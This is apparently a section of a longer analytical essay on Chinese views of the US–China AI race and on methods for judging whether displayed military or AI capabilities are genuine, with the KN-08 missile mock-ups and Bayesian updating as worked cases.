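In September 2026, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley figures that AI might destroy humanity, China dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The dismissal makes it less likely that the warnings frightened Beijing into spending, but a government can privately fund a response to a threat it has publicly dismissed.

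### The Chinese argument about AI spending

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks America is chasing something that may not exist. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, he compares the American search for superintelligence to a Daoist's pursuit of immortality. He writes that Americans fear China will get there first and hope to win the whole contest by getting there themselves. He prefers what China calls "AI plus", the use of AI in mines, ports, hospitals and factories, and likens Chinese AI to "an experienced and skilled craftsman".

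Di expected AI speculation to reach hysteria between 2026 and 2030 and then collapse, and he advised investors to move into gold, silver and Chinese currency. But he did not want China to spend less, and he recommended subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss.

Di's technical forecast was that AI might approach the hoped-for breakthrough without ever reaching it, but the results of 2026 in mathematics and on tests such as ARC-AGI-3 make an early levelling-off look much less likely. His financial forecast could still come true, because investors can pay too much for a technology that works. Di makes this point about the internet, which transformed the American economy even though technology shares fell by more than 70%.

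Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AI institute in Beijing, attacked Chinese AI hype in a speech on 29 March 2025. According to China Media Project, he said that "our own limited understanding", not foreign restrictions, was really holding China back. He blamed journalists for exaggerating and officials for basing policy on their stories. If China only repeated the American path of computing power, algorithms and deployment, he said, "we will always be followers". He wanted research into the nature of intelligence, his own institute's field, so he stood to gain from the change. About two weeks later, a Peking University institute issued a "clarification" saying that some media had misrepresented him.

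Zhu comes closest in this debate to alleging misallocation, because he thinks the American example has drawn Chinese money towards the wrong research. But he blames Chinese editors and officials for this, and does not suggest that Americans intended it.

Other doubts are about duplication. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, collects many of them:

- Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, said that people exaggerate isolated successes and so promise too much.
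- Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that if every province built the same things, the result could be overcapacity and "a tangle of bad debts".
- Robin Li, the head of the internet company Baidu, said in 2023 that "repeatedly developing foundational models is a tremendous waste of social resources". Baidu already had such a model, and he wanted developers to build applications on a few existing ones.

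In July 2025, Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Investment does seem to have been wasted, and China Media Project cites a report that many new data centres were empty. But provinces had earlier duplicated one another's solar panel and electric car projects, so they could have done the same with AI without an American display to prompt them.

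Huang Ping, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, wants China to spend more. *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Huang calls the contest a "knockout game" and asks for "unconventional" ways of funding talent. An essay translated in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question* takes a middle position and recommends rough parity in the most urgent areas. Lu Chuanying (2026), in a collection from Tsinghua University, thinks that both countries are acting rationally, though the American path risks depending too heavily on one technical approach and the Chinese path risks slower breakthroughs and higher coordination costs.

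### Whether the Chinese military overestimates AI

Takagi (2025), a Japanese colonel, surveyed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the Chinese military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published in 2023 for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* Of these, 132 mentioned the military use of AI, most often to help commanders make decisions. The writers knew about unreliable data, enemy deception and weapons that might escape control, but they supported the reform because they believed AI would create new forms of war in which many of the old problems would no longer matter.

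Their reasoning relied partly on published American test scores. Takagi reports the argument that AI had beaten 90% of candidates in the American bar exam and would therefore probably surpass most commanders. The 90% was OpenAI's figure for GPT-4, and a later reanalysis ranked the model well below that. Even an accurate score would be weak evidence of ability to command in war, where there is no list of questions with known answers.

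In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) found more doubt in specialist journals. In 59 papers from 2020 to 2022, Chinese defence experts worried about poor military data, weak testing, insecure networks and AI that commanders could not trust. Many thought the PLA was behind the American military. They were writing mainly for one another, so they had less reason to exaggerate than a general addressing the public. Both studies can show what Chinese officers think about AI, but neither covers budgets, so they cannot show what the PLA has bought as a result.

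Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), writing in a Shanghai policy journal, come closest to describing how an accidental decoy would work on China. They say that a country's arms decisions depend more directly on how threatened it feels than on the threat itself, that an exaggerated sense of threat can lead to overreaction, and that military AI is hard for outsiders to inspect. But they also present China's DF-41 and DF-17 missiles as answers to American AI, citing reports on the missiles from 2017 and 2019. Most of the American systems they discuss are newer than those reports, so China probably built the missiles for other reasons.

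In the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University describes the same pressure on both countries. Each sees the other's new deployments as a reason to spend as much or more, and either could win the race and still lose its security.

### Comparisons with the missile gap and Star Wars

Some American critics think the United States is repeating its late-1950s mistake over Soviet missiles. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, rejects the argument that slowing American development would let China win, saying it misreads Beijing's capabilities. *Do we have an AI gap?* compares Senator McCormick's warnings about Chinese AI with the campaign over Soviet missiles, and notes that the United States spent the money before the truth came out. Chinese experts quoted by Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*,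 also say that anxiety about China is distorting American priorities. That article appeared in the state newspaper *Global Times*, and Beijing would benefit if Washington relaxed.

*The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, as saying that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more of them. But a country that leads in AI, he says, can use its better AI to build the next generation, so a rival that falls behind may never recover.

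If Brose is right, it makes sense to spend heavily to guard against even an unlikely Chinese lead, although in the earlier budget example the same fear made a ministry easier to exploit with a decoy. So far, Chinese open models have trailed American ones by three to eight months. This does not refute Brose, because his argument is about AI that improves itself faster than anyone else can follow. He works for Anduril, which sells AI weapons, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

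Siskind (2026) compares a Chinese AI model to Sputnik in *China's Sputnik moment*. Sputnik and the missile gap both date from the autumn of 1957, but Sputnik was a real satellite and the gap was a forecast. An open-weight Chinese model is more like Sputnik, because anyone can run it and see what it does. A prediction that China is about to take the lead is more like the forecast of 500 missiles. Singh (2026) argues in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that outsiders cannot tell which side is ahead and must rely on figures from people with a financial interest in them. This is too strong for released models, which government testers can evaluate, but fair for private ones.

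Writers have also compared the AI race with Star Wars, Reagan's missile-defence programme. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* places the contest in a line of Cold War technology races that includes Star Wars, and TechSoda's *The New Star War?* opens with Reagan's 1983 speech. The comparison need not mean that Washington is exaggerating AI to make China overspend. Di, Zhu, Huang and Lu do not say that it is, and Di thinks Americans sincerely believe in superintelligence. The comparison is also a poor guide to what China will do, since the Soviet Union spent much less in response to Star Wars than is commonly believed.

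The United States now spends far more on AI than China. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that America is pouring resources into an elusive finish line while Chinese companies put "good enough" AI to use on a huge scale. If so, the United States is misallocating its investment, but that would not show that a Chinese display caused it. Private companies provide most of the money and expect to earn it back from customers.

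### When the spending would count as misallocation

Whether a government misallocated money depends on the true state of the displayed capability, which in AI changes within months. A government may respond to a false claim that has become true by the time its programme is ready, as happened with Google's film of Gemini and China's mock-up drones. In that case, it spent too early rather than on the wrong thing.

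In a hypothetical case, a ministry believes a false claim about a rival's AI and spends 100 units on computers to counter it. The capability arrives two years later, when the same computing power costs half as much. The ministry could have waited and paid 50, so it has wasted up to 50. If the capability arrives after one year, when the computers would have cost about 71, the waste falls to about 29. The waste is smaller still if the ministry found other uses for the machines in the meantime. An early purchase therefore wastes less when AI progresses faster and more when chip prices fall faster.

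The clearest misallocation would be a programme with one narrow purpose, such as a defence against a weapon that the rival never managed to build. Much AI spending would be hard to call wasted even if the display that prompted it had been false, because it goes on general-purpose computers and trained people. Data centres are less specialised than attack drones, and researchers can change subject more easily than factories can change products.

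Analysts also don't know how much China would have invested without AlphaGo, Stargate or American export controls. Private spending makes this harder to estimate, because a company reports the same expense whether it buys chips out of fear of a rival or to serve customers. Internal papers might separate the two motives, but governments and companies are unlikely to release them for decades.

Judging AI spending too early can also cause harm. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency began a ten-year, $1 billion programme in machine intelligence to keep the United States ahead of its technological rivals. According to Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon came to see the programme as a serious failure. Funders, including the military, then avoided large investments in AI and abandoned promising research areas.

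## Methods for discounting a display

An analyst who sees a new weapon in a parade already has some idea of how likely the state is to have the weapon, and has to decide how far the parade should change that estimate. The size of the change depends on how often a state without the weapon would stage the same parade.

### A worked update

The figures in this example are illustrative. An analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has fielded a new attack drone, meaning that ordinary units hold it, train with it and can use it. Then the drone appears in a parade. The analyst guesses that the rival would parade it 90% of the time if units had it and 60% of the time if they didn't, because governments often parade prototypes and mock-ups.

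The calculation is easiest in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The parade is 90/60 = 1.5 times as likely if the drone is in service, so the odds rise to 0.375, a chance of 27%. Later the analyst finds orders for spare parts and reports of a training course, in sources unrelated to the parade. Such records would turn up 70% of the time if the drone were in service and 10% of the time if it were not, so finding them multiplies the odds by 7, to about 2.6, a chance of 72%. The last column applies these estimates to the earlier budget example, in which a ministry has 100 units to spend.

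| Evidence | Likely if fielded | Likely if not | Ratio | Estimate afterwards | Best spending on a counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 20% | 4 |
| Parade | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 7 |
| Purchase and training records | 70% | 10% | 7 | 72% | 34 |

The parade changes the estimate little because a state without the drone could stage one too. The records are stronger evidence only if such states rarely fake them. If they would do so half the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.4, and the analyst puts the chance that the state has the drone at 34% instead of 72%.

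An analyst can also overestimate a capability by counting repeated displays as separate evidence. Treating five parades as independent multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times and gives an estimate of 65%, although the same mock-ups may have appeared each time. A failed search is evidence too, so if a thorough search after a single parade turns up no records, the estimate drops from 27% to 11%.

These percentages are guesses, but writing them down shows what people disagree about. An analyst who thinks states parade unfinished weapons only 10% of the time would raise the probability that the weapon is finished from 20% to 69% based on the parade alone.

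### Photographs of the KN-08

On 15 April 2012, six trucks carried large missiles of an unknown type through Pyongyang. Western analysts named the missile the KN-08, and newspapers described it as an ICBM. Three days later, two German rocket engineers, Markus Schiller and Robert Schmucker, reported that all six were mock-ups. According to AFP's *N. Korea 'missiles' at parade were mock-ups* (2012), they noticed that the surfaces of the warheads rippled, although a real warhead has to survive re-entry. The missiles appeared to have liquid-fuel valves, but road-mobile missiles of that size always burned solid fuel. The parade missiles could not have been bolted securely to their launch tables, and the cable ducts were in slightly different places on each one.

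The physicist David Wright agreed that the KN-08 missiles were mock-ups. In *North Korea's New Missile*, Wright (2012) estimated that the KN-08 was about 18 metres long and 2 metres wide, compared with 30 and 2.4 metres for the Unha-3, North Korea's satellite launcher. With the technology North Korea seemed to have, a liquid-fuelled missile that small could not carry enough propellant for an intercontinental flight, and he judged that North Korea was far from able to build a large solid-fuel missile.

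Schilling (2013), in *A Revised Assessment of the North Korean KN-08 ICBM*, measured the missile from photographs, using the truck that carried it for scale. The truck's Chinese manufacturer had published its length as 20.11 metres, so he could measure the missile's length to within about 3% and its width to within about 5%. He then worked out which engines North Korea could fit inside. He concluded that the country could build a working ICBM of that shape, though the missile would be unreliable and available only in small numbers.

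The two sides mainly disagreed about what a mock-up implies. Arms Control Wonk's *Real Fake Missiles?* (2012) noted that American intelligence spotted two dummy missiles in North Korea in 1994, and that the rockets North Korea launched in 1998 and 2006 resembled them. The missiles in a second parade, in July 2013, were much more alike than the six in the first. 38 North's *Real Fake Missiles* (2013) matched their rivets to those on wreckage the South Korean navy had recovered from an Unha-3, and said a test flight could come at any time.

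Schiller, Schmucker and Kim (2014) replied in *Assessment of North Korea's Latest ICBM Mock-Up* that the rivets left room for an engine compartment at most half a metre long, while engines for such a rocket would need at least three times that. Soviet designers had sunk engines into the fuel tank to shorten their submarine missiles, but the KN-08 was nearly two metres shorter than its truck, so there was no need to save space. Schiller and his colleagues thought the mock-ups had too many such mistakes to be a clever deception.

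The KN-08 never flew, and CSIS's *Hwasong-13 (KN-08, KN-14)* says that North Korea never deployed it and has probably abandoned it. But on 4 July 2017 North Korea launched the Hwasong-14, which climbed to 2,800 km and came down about 930 km away. CSIS's *North Korea Tests ICBM* says this implies a range of up to 7,000 km on a flatter path, enough to reach Alaska. The missile had a new and more powerful engine, whereas Schilling had left new engines out of his calculations and the sceptics had reasoned from the old ones.

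Schiller and Schmucker were right about the objects in the photographs, and right to doubt that the KN-08 would ever become a real missile. Their opponents were right that North Korea was working towards an ICBM, but wrong about which missile it would be and how soon it would fly. Close study of an image can show whether an object would work, but reveals much less about what else its owner is building. In April 2017 North Korea paraded another new missile, and according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, most experts wondered whether it was an enlarged or shortened version of a known missile. It flew a month later and turned out to be an entirely new design.

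Publishing an analysis also helps the other side make better fakes. Schiller and colleagues kept their most convincing findings to themselves so that North Korea could not correct the errors, and they suspected that the 2013 mock-ups looked better because the world had laughed at the first ones. Finding no mistakes in a later parade is therefore weaker evidence that the missiles are real than finding none in 2012 would have been.

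### Purchases, units and test sites

Commercial records established where the trucks came from. Arms Control Wonk's *DPRK ICBM Items* (2012) identified them as a Chinese model, the WS51200, and pointed to company announcements about its first production, one of which the company had since taken down. United Nations investigators later reported that a Chinese company had exported six of the trucks, supposedly for carrying timber. Wright warned readers not to infer from the trucks' origin that China had helped with the missile.

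Lists of what a military has in service are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. In 2012 the US Air Force's intelligence centre listed another North Korean missile, the Musudan, as deployed with fewer than 50 launchers, though nobody had seen it fly. When North Korea tested it in 2016, most of the launches failed, so although units may well have had the missile, they couldn't have relied on it.

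Tests are harder to fake than parades because they use up hardware and leave physical traces. On 25 November 2026, in *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine*, Zwirko (2026) inferred a probable engine test from satellite images. He suggested that North Korea might have timed it as a rebuff to President Trump, who was hoping to meet Kim Jong Un, but a test meant as a political message can still show that an engine ran.

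Counting tests is less reliable, because countries differ in how many they need. Comparing test counts had helped to discredit the supposed missile gap, but it worked less well for North Korea. In 2014 Schiller and colleagues noted that North Korea had reportedly run five engine tests in the previous year, while SpaceX had needed 28 firings to qualify one revised engine. They concluded that five was far too few for a serious programme, but North Korea's first ICBM flew successfully on its first attempt.

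Comparing old and new images of a site can reveal its real purpose, because a state can disguise it for one satellite pass much more easily than for a decade of them. The Soviet Union built two deep bunkers near Moscow for its wartime leadership and made them look like research centres from above. According to *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020), a history by a former analyst in the CIA's journal, a US Air Force group exposed them in the early 1980s by comparing ten years of photographs.

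### Looking for deception on purpose

The best-known method for testing whether a display is a trick is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece fits each explanation. The analyst discards evidence that fits every explanation, as a parade often does, and chooses the explanation with the fewest contradictions. Heuer's own text, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls this a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

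Heuer's method had at least one clear success. In March 1990 a fire seemed to have destroyed Libya's chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and American intelligence reported the fire as real. An analyst who had just taken the CIA's deception course reworked the evidence with Heuer's method and found that the plant was still working. The Libyans had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres to make smoke and sent ambulances. This was a display of weakness, and believing it would have led a rival to spend too little.

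Outside pressure led the CIA to create the course. Bruce, who served in several of the units he describes, says that American intelligence had almost no specialists in foreign deception until William Casey became its director in 1981. Casey had support from the White House and from senators who thought the agencies were naive. The CIA set up a group of fewer than ten analysts in 1982 and ran its first course in 1985. After Casey left in 1987, managers broke up the group and later dropped the course. James Woolsey revived the work in the 1990s, and a graduate programme trained more than 750 people between 2002 and 2015. Even so, Bruce thinks the discipline as a whole was close to collapse within a year or two of the 2002 failure over Iraqi weapons.

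He gives three reasons. The work did not fit neatly into any department. Managers thought that once every analyst knew something about deception, nobody needed to specialise in it. Terrorism and wars also always looked more urgent than a possible deception. The specialists were unpopular too, because each deception they uncovered exposed a mistake by colleagues.

There was also a better reason for the resistance. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, saw Soviet deception almost everywhere, and the resulting suspicion of a Soviet defector harmed the agency's own operations. Officers who had lived through this did not want another office looking for deception.

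Bruce wants to bring the specialists back. He cites a study of 161 deceptions between 1914 and 1972, which found that more than 90% worked, and his own review of eight intelligence failures, which found that deception was a factor in six. The 90% figure is probably too high because, as Heuer noted, historians write more about deceptions that succeed. One of the eight failures also partly weakens his case. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts took the lack of evidence for Iraqi weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. More alertness to deception would not obviously have helped, since the analysts were already using deception to explain the missing evidence.

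### How well the methods do in experiments

Heuer's method has had few rigorous tests. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a trial that randomly assigned 50 analysts either to be trained to use the method or to work as they liked. The analysts read about a detained man from an invented region with four tribes. They were given the size of each tribe and statistics on 12 traits, such as language and age, and estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The correct probabilities could be calculated with the same arithmetic as in the parade example.

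The analysts who used the method were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the others by 21. The gap was small enough to be chance, but there was no evidence that the method helped. Random guesses would have been off by 33. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with the method and 154% without it. Adjusting each person's answers to total 100% cut the error by about a third. The trained group was much better at judging which traits were informative, but its final answers were no more accurate.

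The scoring rule may be part of the problem, because it counts only contradictions and so discards evidence that strongly supports one explanation. In a test of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets, almost everyone who weighed the evidence for and against each explanation changed their answer when the reliability of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who counted contradictions alone did so, but that group had just nine people.

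None of this measures how well analysts see through a display. Analysts in the 50-analyst trial even had instructions to assume that a truth serum had made the detained man answer truthfully. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) comes closer because it used evidence from sources of varying reliability, but an unreliable source is easier to allow for than an opponent who chooses what the analyst sees.

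Training in probability has a somewhat better record. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) covers four years of forecasting tournaments funded by the American intelligence agencies. Forecasters who took a lesson of less than an hour did 6–11% better than untrained ones, on a score based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The questions were about world politics, not suspected bluffs, so it is unknown how much of the gain would carry over to parades and test videos. A general warning to be suspicious might do harm by leading analysts to doubt real weapons as readily as false ones. Most of the genuine plans among Whaley's captured war plans were dismissed as fakes, which is consistent with this concern.

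### What a display costs its sender

By the signalling argument, an analyst should ask whether a state without the capability could afford the same display. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which sorts costly signals into four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
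- **Sunk costs:** spending money at the outset that the sender can't get back.
- **Instalment costs:** taking on expenses that continue for years.
- **Reducible costs:** paying up front a price that the sender can recoup over time.

The CSET study is about intentions, such as whether a company will keep a promise to test its models. Instalment costs are probably the most useful signal for judging capability. A company that claims to be training ever larger models has to keep paying for chips, buildings and electricity, and outsiders can see some of that spending. The spending shows that the company has the means to train such models, but not that the models are any good. A promise is weaker evidence, especially from a government that its own press can't embarrass.

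The trucks were the costly part of North Korea's display. 38 North's *North Korea’s New Long-Range Missile* (2012) argued that the country had probably bought them in China and modified them extensively for the new missile, "not just for show". Heavy trucks were hard for a country under sanctions to get, so buying six for a single parade would have been extravagant. Five years later, trucks of this type carried the Hwasong-14. An analyst who looked only at the trucks would have made a better forecast than most.

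### Testing AI models

A film of an AI model succeeding at a task can be discounted in much the same way as a parade. Suppose a weak model succeeds one time in ten and a strong one six times in ten, as in the simulated network attacks described earlier. If the company can film ten attempts and publish the best, the strong model will almost certainly produce a success, and the weak one will do so 65% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, the same as for the parade, so an analyst who starts with a 20% probability that the model is strong should raise it only to 28%.

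If the company instead announces a single attempt beforehand and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 6 and the estimate rises to 60%. Two announced successes in a row would raise it to 90%. The analyst therefore needs to know how many attempts there were and who chose which ones to show.

Repeated trials by an outsider give better evidence, but a handful is not enough. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. A model that fails all 30 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 10%.

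The other checks described earlier, such as held-out tests, a standard set-up and running the released weights, make it harder for a developer to exaggerate its model's abilities. But they usually cover only the models that outsiders can use, so an analyst who is nearly certain about a released model may still know very little about the laboratory's best one.

### When disbelief is the mistake

In June 1943 British aircraft photographed what looked like large rockets at Peenemünde, a German research station on the Baltic coast. At a meeting with Churchill on 29 June, his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, argued that they were probably a hoax to distract the British from some other weapon. He assumed that a rocket of that size would have to burn solid fuel, which seemed impractical. R. V. Jones, the head of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, replied that a successful hoax would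 only lead the British to bomb a research station that Germany really needed. By Jones's account, he also had a German circular about petrol coupons that listed Peenemünde near the top of its recipients, suggesting that the station was important.

Churchill sided with Jones, and the Royal Air Force bombed the station in August. The rocket was the V-2, which burned liquid fuel and began hitting London in September 1944. If Churchill had sided with Cherwell, the raid might have come later or not at all. Some Western analysts made Cherwell's mistake about the Soviet RT-2 in 1965.

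Cherwell and the sceptics of 2012 both reasoned that a weapon was impossible with the technology they knew the other side had. Such arguments are often right at the time but go out of date without warning. 38 North's *A New ICBM for North Korea?* (December 2015) estimated that the redesigned KN-08 would enter service in 2020 or later, which was a reasonable judgment about that missile. The Hwasong-14 flew 19 months later, years before most Western experts had believed possible, according to Bangor Daily News (2017).

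Governments also accuse rivals of faking displays for political effect. In October 2026 North Korea's missile chief, Jang Chang Ha, said it was "hard to believe" that a South Korean glide vehicle had flown at hypersonic speed. Seoul promptly rejected this (Zwirko, 2026, *North Korean missile chief accuses South of faking hypersonic weapon test*). Jang would want to belittle the weapon whether or not it worked, so his remark should hardly change anyone's estimate of its capability.

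How sure an analyst must be before ignoring a display depends on how the harm of being unprepared compares with the cost of preparing. Suppose a countermeasure costs C and would prevent harm H if the weapon is real. Ignoring the display makes sense only if the probability that the weapon is real is below C/H. If the harm is ten times the cost, that limit is 10%. In the parade example, an analyst who searched for records and found none would still put the probability at 11%, and so should narrowly favor preparing. But the estimate is so close to the limit that a cheaper or more flexible response is worth looking for.

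### Spending that pays off either way

In the earlier budget example, the ministry could buy only two things, a counter to the displayed capability A and a counter to the real threat B. A third option, such as better radar or trained crews, might work against both but be only 70% as effective against each as a dedicated weapon. In that example, a general tool is worth buying if it is more than half as effective as a dedicated one, because each unit works against both A and B.

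| Budget of 100 units | Value if A is false | Value if A is real |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated weapons, ministry 20% sure that A is real | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| Dedicated weapons, ministry 80% sure | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| 28 units on general tools, 72 on countering B | 9.6 | 14.0 |

The option in the last row is best for a ministry that is only 20% sure the capability is real. The ministry loses very little if the display was a bluff, and if the capability is real, it does almost as well as a ministry that believed in it from the start. A sender also gains much less from fooling a ministry that chooses this option. The result depends heavily on the 70% figure, though, and makers of general-purpose equipment have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

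In March 2013 Chuck Hagel, the US defence secretary, announced 14 more missile interceptors for Alaska, at a cost of nearly $1 billion, partly because of the KN-08, a road-mobile missile that North Korea had paraded in 2012. He also cited a nuclear test and a satellite launch, both of which were real. The parade missiles were mock-ups of something that never flew. But the interceptors were not specific to the KN-08, and the Pentagon finished installing them in late 2017, a few months after North Korea's Hwasong-14 showed that the threat existed. They might still fail to stop a missile, since the system had hit its target in only about half its tests.

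Schiller and colleagues thought the KN-08 was a fake, but they still wanted the United States and its allies to consider more interceptors and a shared radar network. They preferred defences that could handle missiles of all ranges, which would be useful against the shorter-range missiles that North Korea certainly had.

A ministry can also spend in stages. For example, a defence programme might last twelve years, with design taking the first seven years and a fifth of the money. A ministry that started designing after the 2012 parade, and committed to building only after a successful ICBM flight, would have the defence by 2024. One that waited until the 2017 flight to start would have it in 2029. If the threat had disappeared in 2017 instead, the first ministry would have lost about a seventh of the programme's cost. Staging only works if the ministry can stop at that point, which may be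 difficult because the programme's backers will have had five years to find other reasons to continue.
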